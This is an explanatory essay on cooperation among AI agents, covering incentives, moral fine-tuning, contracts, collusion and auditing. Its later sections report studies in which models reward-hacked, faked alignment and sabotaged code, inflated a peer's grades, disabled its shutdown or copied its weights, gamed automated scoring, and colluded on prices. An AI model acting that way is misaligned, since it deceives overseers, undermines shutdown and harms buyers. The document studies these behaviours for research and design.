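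MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it on coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to work on code from the research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

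How far the misconduct spread depended on how the researchers described the task. When they stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking a rule makes it more like an agent that breaks rules, and this happens less when the model has permission because it is only following instructions.

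The training rewarded bad conduct rather than good conduct, so this isn't crowding out. The study does show that rewarding one behaviour can change others, and that the change depends on what the rewarded act means. A badly enforced rule could create the same conditions. Suppose one of the firms trains its agent to finish jobs quickly, and the engineer catches the agent only one in four times it floods the queue. Most floods will then be rewarded even though the rules forbid them. The study gives the engineer some reason to worry that such an agent would also stop trimming its jobs, but a result from coding tasks may not carry over to a shared queue.

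### How to test for crowding out

Researchers could simulate the engineer's cluster. The platform could count the jobs each agent submitted but couldn't detect whether the agent had trimmed them. The researchers would know the smallest workable size of every job, so they could measure this considerate behaviour themselves. They would not instruct the agents to be selfish or prosocial. Before the main experiment, they would adjust the payoffs until the agents held back and trimmed their jobs about half the time, leaving room for change in either direction.

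Each group of agents would then go through three stages. There would be no incentive in the first, an incentive in the second and none again in the third. The researchers would write the rules themselves, so that no group could negotiate a different contract, and assign the groups to these conditions at random:

| Condition in the second stage | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| No incentive | How behaviour drifts over time anyway |
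| Small fine for flooding the queue | Whether the mere presence of a fine weakens goodwill |
| Large fine for flooding the queue | Whether goodwill falls further as the fine grows |
| Payment for holding back | Whether rewards and fines differ |
| Monitoring with no penalty | Whether being watched is enough |
| Charge equal to the small fine, described as an ordinary cost of running jobs | Whether the meaning of a fine matters apart from its size |

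The main measure would be how often agents trimmed their jobs. It would be good evidence of crowding out if a fine reduced flooding but agents also trimmed less than those in the group with no incentive. In the third stage, half the agents would keep their memory of the earlier stages and half would start without it. Since the weights stay fixed, agents without that memory should behave as they did at first, and any lasting effect of the fine should appear only in those that kept their memory.

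The researchers should also measure how much goodwill remains in the conduct that the fine does cover. Take an agent in the running prisoner's dilemma that knows its partner will cooperate. If it values a point for its partner at *w* times its own and faces a fine of *F* for defecting, cooperating is better for it by

*d* = 3*w* − 2 + *F*

Suppose *w* is one half and the agent's choices follow the formula used earlier to estimate λ, with a β of 2. Without a fine, the agent cooperates 27 per cent of the time. A fine of 1 point should raise that to 73 per cent if the agent's goodwill is unaffected. If cooperation rises only to 50 per cent, *w* has fallen to one third. The fine has then nearly doubled cooperation but reduced the agent's goodwill by a third. The researchers would need to repeat this with several payoffs, since a fine might also change β. They would also need to test agents told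 to be selfish, to check that the fine has the expected direct effect.

Researchers could test whether incentives weaken cooperation through training by training copies of one model under each incentive and another copy on the same tasks without one, then testing them all without incentives. Some copies would learn that flooding is wrong and carries a fine, and others that it is allowed for a fee.

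The choice of model would matter as much as the design. Four of Huang and colleagues' five models had an estimated λ of about zero, so incentives would have little goodwill to weaken. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might be a better candidate, because it kept cooperating with generous partners through the last round of de Melo and colleagues' experiment.

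## Training cooperation into agents compared with enforcing it

Most of the models Huang and colleagues tested showed almost no goodwill towards other agents, so a designer who wants prosocial agents may have to train them. Training can change how an agent behaves everywhere. The designer could instead leave the agents as they are and enforce cooperation through contracts, each of which changes what an agent gains from one dealing.

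### Rewarding moral choices

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. The reward is usually the agent's own score. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) uses moral rewards instead. The utilitarian reward is the total payoff of both players. The deontological reward penalizes an agent for breaking the rule against defecting on a partner that has just cooperated.

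In the running prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian reward for cooperating is 6 if the partner cooperates and 5 if it defects, compared with 5 and 2 for defecting. An agent trained on it should therefore cooperate with everyone, even partners that never cooperate. The deontological reward allows an agent to defect against a defector.

Tennant and colleagues trained a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that had first learned to maximise their own payoff partly unlearned that strategy after moral training. The researchers also tested four other simple two-player games, and some of the moral strategies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general moral principle. That seems right, since an agent that picks the kinder of two listed moves might still not trim its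 jobs on the engineer's cluster.

### Teaching a preference by example

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 worked examples to train a self-interested version of GPT-4o and another 400 to train a moral one. The moral version follows Alger and Weibull's formula with a κ of one half, so it gives equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way.

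Each example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. In one of them, the players get 81 points each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves its partner with 34. A self-interested player that moves second defects on a cooperator, because 90 is more than 81. If it moves first, it expects the other player to cooperate 28 per cent of the time after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection. Cooperating is then worth

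0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2

and defecting is worth

0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

so even a self-interested player cooperates when it moves first. The model learns from this reasoning as well as from the answer.

Lu and colleagues then tested both versions on new payoffs and on two games that weren't in the examples. One was the trust game, in which one player can invest money with another, who may return part of the proceeds or keep everything. The other was a version of the ultimatum game described earlier.

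| Behaviour | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, % | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Returns money in the trust game, % | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Accepts the offer in the ultimatum game, % | 92 | 56 | 49 |
| Estimated κ | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Training worked well for players moving second in the prisoner's dilemma but carried over unevenly to the other games. The self-interested version returned money in the trust game more than half the time, though a self-interested player would never do so. In the ultimatum game, it never accepted an offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10. According to Lu and colleagues, a player that follows the moral formula accepts any offer, but the moral version refused about half of the offers it received.

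Lu and colleagues also tested the agents in a pricing game, in which two sellers set prices for 300 rounds. They ran each pairing three times under each of two prompts. In a single round, self-interested sellers would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. Sellers that followed the moral formula would charge about 1.71, because each would consider what it would earn if both raised their prices. But when the prompt encouraged competition, the moral agents often charged slightly less than 1.47. The formula gives no weight to customers, so the model had apparently learned a different idea of morality from the one that Lu and colleagues used to write the examples.

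The two versions also differed outside economic games. Lu and colleagues asked each version how willing it would be to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The self-interested version's answer fell from 87.5 out of 100 when the other passenger was a coworker to 20 when it was a family member. The moral version's answer barely changed, from 67 to about 66. *MoralReason* objects that such training, including Lu and colleagues' work, has been limited to games. These results partly meet that objection, but the answers are hypothetical and the model loses nothing by giving them.

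### Training agents to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning left all the agents they trained playing greedily, including those that had started out fairly cooperative. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in pairs on three repeated games and rewarded each agent for its own score.

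The most complicated game, Trust-and-Split, resembles a negotiation. In each round the players divide ten coins. Each player has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for everything, they get five coins each, for an average of 27.5 points. If they honestly reveal their hands and give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50.

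Piche and colleagues' remedy was a method called Advantage Alignment, which Duque and others had developed for much smaller networks. It makes an action more or less likely according to

*A* + *cHB*

Here *A* is how much better the action turned out for the agent than it could usually expect in that position, and *B* is the same figure for its partner. *H* is the sum of the agent's *A* values from earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones, and *c* is a positive number that the researchers choose.

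Suppose the agent loses 1 point by giving up some coins, its partner gains 3, and *c* is 1. If the agent has done well recently, so that *H* is 1, the sum is −1 + 3 = 2 and giving becomes more likely. If its partner has been exploiting it and *H* is −1, the sum is −1 − 3 = −4 and giving becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and to stop cooperating with partners that exploit it.

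The researchers also trained some agents on the pair's total score. The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for three kinds of agent, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| First agent trained on | Second agent trained on | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total score | Total score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
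| Total score | Own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Total score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the total score are the closest to prosocial agents with a high λ. They scored almost perfectly with each other but lost nearly two thirds of their points when paired with a greedy partner. The reciprocal agents gave up about a sixth of the possible points when they met each other, in return for good protection against greedy agents.

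They also took advantage of generous partners, so they weren't prosocial. Their method depends on seeing what a partner has done, and Trust-and-Split makes this easy by revealing both hands and both proposals after every round. In the software project with hidden effort, a reciprocal agent would have much less to react to. Training for reciprocity therefore protects cooperation mainly where conduct is visible, which is also where contracts work.

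Piche and colleagues tested the agents against new opponents by training a fresh 7-billion-parameter model to earn as much as it could from a fixed partner. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, the learner began to win after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to insist that scissors beat rock. Against a reciprocal agent, the learner couldn't gain an advantage and learned to cooperate instead.

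The method isn't yet dependable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and when the researchers tried another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs failed, producing malformed text. They trained separate agents for each game, so the results don't show whether an agent that learned to reciprocate in one game would do so in another.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should treat other agents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people and organisations whose instructions Claude should follow from everyone else it deals with. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent that side's interests. It should be courteous to AI agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions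 and may treat hostile agents with suspicion. OpenAI's Model Spec gives no authority by default to instructions that arrive through a tool, so the model can use a message that another agent sends this way as information but shouldn't treat it as a command.

These norms require less than Huang and colleagues do. An agent can negotiate honestly and politely and still have a λ close to zero, provided it doesn't accept a worse deal for its user just because the other side would gain more. Most users would presumably want such an agent. But a model could then follow its developer's norms and still fill the engineer's queue with its own firm's jobs, as long as it did so openly and within the rules.

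### Contracts between selfish agents

Christoffersen and colleagues left their agents selfish and let them agree to change their own rewards. One agent proposes a contract, which sets a payment for each possible action and may include another payment on signing. If any agent vetoes it, they all play the original game. If everyone accepts, a program adds the payments to their rewards. The payments sum to zero, so a contract only moves reward between agents.

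Suppose A proposes the earlier contract for the prisoner's dilemma, which makes an agent that defects on a cooperator give that partner 3 points. Each agent would gain 2 points from the contract, but A can also require B to give it 2 points as part of the deal. B would then end up with 1 point, the same as if it refused, and A would get 5. Because the proposer can claim the whole gain, it does best by making that gain as large as possible. This reasoning is part of Christoffersen and colleagues' proof that a rich enough choice of contracts leads to the highest total.

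The result is efficient but can be very unfair. Letting both sides make proposals doesn't easily fix this, because an agent may use its own proposal to strengthen its position before the other makes one. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the best total is then no longer guaranteed. They suggest limiting the size of payments, which may give up some efficiency for fairness.

They tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games. In one, an ambulance is stuck behind cars that are about to merge into a single lane. The ambulance loses 100 points for each moment of delay and each car loses only 1, but the cars have no reason of their own to let it pass. Under the contract, the ambulance pays each car according to how far behind the ambulance it is at the merge, and cars ahead of the ambulance pay it. In another game, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is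 clean, and nobody earns anything for cleaning it. A contract lets the others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes.

The agents struggled to learn what a contract was worth while they were still learning to play. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore imposed random contracts for the first 90% of training, and only then let the agents learn to propose and accept contracts. In the three more complex games, this method nearly always did at least as well as training a single controller to maximise everyone's total reward.

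The experiments assume away most of the difficulty of enforcement. No agent can withhold what it owes under a contract, because the program changes its reward directly. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand, with terms that already named the relevant actions, such as removing waste. To be as certain of payment, the engineer would have to hold the firms' money or machine time in advance. She would also have to work out which actions to pay for.

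*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. Its agents played Minecraft and could negotiate contracts, which the system then judged and applied. In one published transcript, two agents agree that one will pay the other 11 emeralds for the extra work of mining diamonds, which leaves them with 37 and 41. The preliminary experiments suggested that contracts improved the outcome.

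Later researchers tested contracts between language models on a much larger scale. Contracts did better than any other mechanism in CoopEval, but the agents in Huang and colleagues' fishing game often agreed on bad ones.

### How the methods compare

| | Trained goodwill | Trained reciprocity | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Every developer or operator whose agents take part | Only the agent's own developer or operator | The parties and whoever enforces the contract |
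| Main cost | Training each version of a model | Training, and losses to new partners that defect | Checking and settling every deal |
| Unforeseen cases | May carry over | May carry over if partners' conduct is visible | No protection unless the terms happen to fit |
| Later fine-tuning | Can remove it | Can remove it | Leaves the terms unchanged |
| Audit | Repeated tests | Repeated tests with different partners | Reading the terms and the logs |
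| Exposure to exploitation | High | Low after the first few rounds | Low where conduct is visible |

Training has a fixed cost, so its cost per deal falls as the number of deals grows. Suppose it costs $20,000 to train goodwill into each new version of a model, and one cent to check and settle each deal's contract. Training is cheaper once a version makes more than two million deals. A popular model could reach that number quickly, but a small firm's specialised model might never reach it.

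Trained dispositions are easy to reverse. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 400 examples, and the rate at which it reciprocated cooperation fell from 98 per cent to zero. An operator could do this on purpose to gain an advantage, but it could also happen by accident, since Piche and colleagues made agents greedy just by rewarding them for doing well. Fine-tuning an agent doesn't change the contract it has signed, but it may make the agent better at finding gaps in that contract, and a contract works only if the agent still cares about the payments.

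An auditor can read a contract and calculate what each party gains from each action, but has to infer a disposition from behaviour. If an agent cooperates in all of 300 independent tests, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that it defects less than about 1 per cent of the time. That could still mean nearly 10,000 defections in a million deals, and the estimate applies only to situations like those tested.

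Good results also don't show why an agent cooperated. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that concern for a partner and calculated self-interest can lead to the same action. They recommend changing one circumstance at a time so that the two explanations predict different behaviour. For example, an auditor can vary whether the partner will find out what the agent did. If the agent cooperates less when its partner won't know, it was cooperating partly to get something in return.

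In Perrault and Wilder's own simulation, agents earn credits by doing tasks, pay 10 credits a round for their computing, and shut down if their balance falls below zero. An agent with 9 credits chooses which tasks it and another agent will do, and the other agent never learns who chose. The researchers found that different models cooperated for substantively different reasons. They also warn that changing the task's framing or the agent's role can greatly change how current models behave. Auditing today's models may therefore reveal little about how they will behave in a new setting.

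This also weakens one of the main arguments for training, that goodwill can guide an agent in situations the rules don't cover. Suppose a cooling failure halves the cluster's capacity overnight, while the contract still allows each firm its usual quota. A considerate agent might notice and hold back, whereas a self-interested one would use its full quota. But Lu and colleagues' agents departed from their intended preferences in games only slightly different from the training examples, so the engineer shouldn't count on trained agents to handle an emergency that nobody trained them for. She could add a clause that reduces quotas whenever capacity falls, but only if she anticipates the problem.

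None of these researchers trained agents with different dispositions and then varied the rules they faced. Huang and colleagues came closest by combining selfish and prosocial prompts with three kinds of contract. In a better experiment, researchers would train some copies of a model on their own score, some on the total score and some with Advantage Alignment. They would then test each kind of agent with and without contracts, in games with and without hidden effort. Next, they could train every copy for a while on an ordinary commercial task and repeat the tests. If only the agents that worked under contracts remained prosocial, that would be a strong reason to combine prosocial training with contracts.

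### How the choice depends on who governs the agents

A company that runs all the agents on its own cluster can train them all on the group's total score. Agents trained this way are weak against greedy partners, but that matters little if they never meet any, and the company does not have to settle contracts between its own departments. It needs to avoid rewarding each agent for its own department's results, since Piche and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would make the agents greedy again. It should also keep some limits on what each agent can do, because a single fault in training could affect all of them.

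The four firms on the engineer's cluster are more like a federation, whose members keep their own interests but accept conditions for taking part. She can require each firm to use a model that has passed a test of its disposition, to keep logs and to deposit money to cover fines. Each firm would still gain by secretly retraining its agent after the test. The engineer could prevent this by hosting approved models herself and letting the firms supply only their jobs and instructions. Selfish instructions could still undermine the training, but she could read them, which is much easier than interpreting a model's weights.

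Contracts can still cover flooding the queue, leaving the trained dispositions to deal with the wasteful jobs she can't detect. Reciprocity is also more useful in a federation than among strangers, because the same four agents meet every day and can remember how the others behaved.

On an open market, an operator can't choose how other agents were trained, and a contract protects it only if somebody can verify what happened and collect the payment. Simple trades can meet those conditions, such as when a platform holds the buyer's money until a file arrives and passes an automatic check. For other deals, the operator can at least train its own agent to reciprocate and to limit how much it risks at once. If two agents exchange 100 points' worth of work in ten equal stages instead of all at once, a partner that cheats at the first stage gains 10 points and loses the rest of the deal. A partner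 can still cheat at the last stage, when it has no later stages to lose, so the operator might make that stage smaller than the others or deal mainly with partners that want to trade again.

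## When agents cooperate at other people's expense

An operator that deals mainly with partners that want to trade again can end up in a reliable group, but outsiders may have less reason to welcome that group. The four agents on the engineer's cluster help everyone when they agree to keep the queue short. But if she auctions a slot that three of them value at 10, 8 and 5 points, those three could agree that only the one that values it most will bid. The winner would then pay nothing instead of 8 points, and she would have 8 points less to spend on new machines.

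The second agreement is collusion, which is cooperation that benefits a group's members by harming outsiders whom competition or independent judgement would have protected. Collusion can be explicit, as when sellers agree on a price, or tacit, as when two sellers each learn that the other will match a high price, without discussing it.

Most of the experiments described so far measure only the players' payoffs, so they can't detect this harm. In CoopEval's price-cutting game, for example, two sellers that never undercut each other get the highest score for cooperation, although their customers would be better off if the sellers scored zero.

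### Two sellers and ten buyers

Suppose two agents sell the same product, which costs them 2 points a unit, and each must charge either 4 or 8 points. Six buyers will pay up to 9 points for one unit, and four will pay up to 5. Everyone buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers share the buyers equally if their prices match.

| Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' total gain | Total for everyone |
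|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 8 | 18 and 18 | 6 | 42 |
| One charges 4, the other 8 | 20 and 0 | 34 | 54 |
| Both charge 4 | 10 and 10 | 34 | 54 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging 8. Self-interested sellers that meet only once will both charge 4. If they both charge 8 instead, they gain 16 points in total but the buyers lose 28, partly because four buyers no longer buy.

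Now suppose each seller maximises its own profit plus λ times the two sellers' total. Undercutting gains a seller 2 points but lowers the pair's total by 16, so charging 8 is an equilibrium once λ reaches one eighth. Cooperation in the running prisoner's dilemma requires a λ of 2, so agents whose λ is far too low to cooperate there could still keep prices high here. But they might instead charge 4, which is also an equilibrium.

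Self-interested sellers can also keep prices high if the right mechanism is in place. Suppose each round has a four-in-five chance of being followed by another, and each seller threatens to charge 4 in every later round if the other undercuts it. Charging 8 is then worth 90 points on average, and undercutting is worth 60. A contract can work even in a single round. If a seller that undercuts its rival must give the rival 11 points, charging 8 is better whatever the rival does.

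Tewolde and colleagues' theorem applies to this game too. The low price is an equilibrium and both sellers strictly prefer the high one, so repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each support a cartel as well as harmless cooperation. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but a program that settles contracts automatically will enforce them unless its designer rules them out. Collusion is therefore a problem both for the school that sets rules for self-interested agents and for the school that relies on prosocial dispositions.

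### Whose welfare should count

Huang and colleagues' prosocial agent gives weight to the group's total payoff, so its behaviour depends on who belongs to the group. The group could include only the other agents, or also their operators, or everyone the agents affect.

An agent usually owns nothing, so its payoff in these games normally stands for its operator's money or machine time. An agent that cares about other agents' payoffs is therefore caring about their operators, which helps to sustain the cartel in the example. If the sellers also count the buyers, undercutting raises both the seller's own profit and the total payoff, which goes from 42 to 54, so the high price is not an equilibrium for any positive λ.

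But counting everyone's gains doesn't always protect the buyers. Suppose all ten would pay up to 9 points. If both sellers charge 8, each earns 30 points, and a seller that undercuts the other earns only 20. The higher price moves 40 points from the buyers to the sellers, but the total for everyone is 70 at either price. Agents that give everyone's gains equal weight will therefore keep charging 8, however large their λ. To protect the buyers, a designer would have to give their gains extra weight or regulate the price.

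An agent also needs to know whom it affects. A seller's agent can see its customers, but an agent that buys up machine time may not know whose jobs will have to wait. Operators who want the extra profit also may not deploy an agent that gives it up for strangers.

Törnberg distinguishes what a population of agents can accomplish together from whether it serves the purposes people have set for it. A high cooperation score is evidence only of what the agents can accomplish. He wants people to decide those purposes, and whoever has that authority to be accountable to everyone affected. In the price example, neither seller's operator is accountable in this way, so the sellers shouldn't decide which contracts the platform will enforce.

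### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could stop collusion in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They couldn't send each other messages, but they could see the recent history of prices, quantities and profits. The researchers prompted them to maximise long-run profit.

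Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, with each making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of this) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded those in the Nash equilibrium. A run scored 4 if, for example, a firm was more than two and a half times as specialised as in equilibrium.

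They compared three conditions:

- Some agents had no rules against collusion.
- Others had a written constitution in their prompts. It banned coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production, and warned that someone might be monitoring them, but it set no penalties.
- The rest faced enforced rules, set out in a governance graph of the kind described earlier. A program checked the market data, fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and firms could regain good standing by spreading their production across both products.

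The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. They ran the market 90 times under each condition.

| Measure | No rules | Written constitution | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4, % | 71.1 | 68.9 | 24.4 |
| Runs scoring 4, % | 50.0 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

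The constitution made little difference on average. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini, though each figure comes from only 15 runs. Enforced rules lowered the score for all six pairings. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the rules didn't work by threat alone.

The experiment is good evidence that a written ban without penalties only weakly restrains agents told to maximise profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also see it as support for their general case for enforced rules, but it included no agents trained to care about buyers, so it doesn't test how well a norm works when agents already hold it. Even the constitution instructed each firm to maximise its own profit within the limits it set.

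Besides imposing penalties, the enforced condition gave firms notices in every round that reported their standing and advised them to diversify, so the advice may explain some of the effect. The monitoring program relied on the same kinds of measures as the collusion score, so firms could have learned to pass its checks without making buyers any better off. Total profit was 16 per cent lower than with no rules, but some of that may be due to the fines. Running the market with the same notices and no fines would separate the effects of advice and punishment, and comparing prices would show whether buyers benefited.

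### Loyalty between models

Cooperation can also harm the people who rely on one agent to check another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models office tasks in which following instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. In one task, a model had to grade another model whose work was bound to fail. Nobody asked the models to protect their peers, but they could read about how well they had worked with those peers before.

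All eight models sometimes protected the other model by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown setting, copying its weights to another server, or pretending to comply. They did this more for cooperative models, but also for uncooperative ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

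This behavior may reflect a reluctance to harm any colleague rather than loyalty among AI systems. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication with five of the same models. The effect was in the same direction in most scenarios, though some rates differed considerably from the original ones. With four models, the replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. The models protected the human about as much as the AI.

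Nobody yet knows why. According to Kahn, the original researchers offer several possible explanations, including role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, and a real preference for keeping other agents running. The cause makes little difference to an operator that uses one agent to assess another, because the grade is unreliable if the assessor cares more about the other agent than about whoever needs an honest answer.

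Rehm found a similar reluctance among agents that voted on laws for a shared fishery. Laws that removed a member passed in 8 per cent of votes when the ballot named that member, and in 55 per cent when the law delayed the removal until a later crisis. But in seven of the eight models, agents were more willing to vote for their own bill when it removed another member than when it removed them.

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate against an outsider's interests without anyone asking them to, but it doesn't show that they cared about one another. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that they were first trying to get around the test's automated scoring, so each may simply have wanted a better result. But Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that gave up their own runs for the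 group, which is harder to explain by self-interest alone. The evidence about motives is also limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI by three investigators, who relied heavily on one of the models involved to search the records.

### Rewarding reports and limiting communication

Competition authorities often reduce or waive the penalty for the first member of a cartel to confess. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Idowu and others (2026), who consider how to adapt this and other measures against human collusion to AI agents.

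In the original price example, suppose a platform catches one cartel in four and fines each seller 20 points. Each seller gains 8 points by colluding and expects to lose only 5 in fines, so collusion is still profitable. The platform would need a fine of more than 32 points to deter it.

Now suppose the first seller to report the cartel pays no fine. If its rival stays silent, a seller gets 18 points by reporting and an average of 13 by staying silent. If its rival reports, the seller gets an average of 8 by reporting too, since either could be first, and −2 by staying silent. Self-interested sellers will therefore both report. Because they can then expect only 8 points each from the cartel, they do better to compete and earn 10, so the same fine of 20 points is now enough to deter the cartel.

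An extra reward could undo this. If the first seller to report also received half of its rival's fine, two sellers that both reported would average 13 points, so they could profit by fixing prices and then reporting themselves.

Goodwill between the sellers can also prevent reporting. A seller that reports a silent partner gains 5 points but lowers the pair's total by 10, so two agents with a λ of one half or more can keep the secret. If they care about everyone, including the platform that collects the fine, they will report, because the reporting seller still gains 5 points and the overall total doesn't change. Rewards for reporting are therefore most useful with agents that are self-interested or also care about outsiders, and least useful with agents that care only about each other.

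Banning private messages would make explicit agreements harder but wouldn't stop tacit collusion. The agents in the Cournot study divided the market without exchanging messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and others in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. Using different models may not prevent collusion either. With no rules, pairs of different models in the Cournot study had an average collusion score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

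Limits on communication can also prevent useful cooperation. In Huang and colleagues' games with hidden effort, unenforced promises greatly improved results. A general ban would lose that benefit, so it makes more sense to restrict communication only where people need agents to act independently. Törnberg, for example, suggests that agents reviewing scientific papers record their judgements before they see one another's.

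The engineer could similarly let the four agents talk freely about the queue but require sealed bids in her auction and forbid them to discuss those bids. She would still need to watch for bids that stay low without discussion, and she could set a minimum price to limit her losses if they do.
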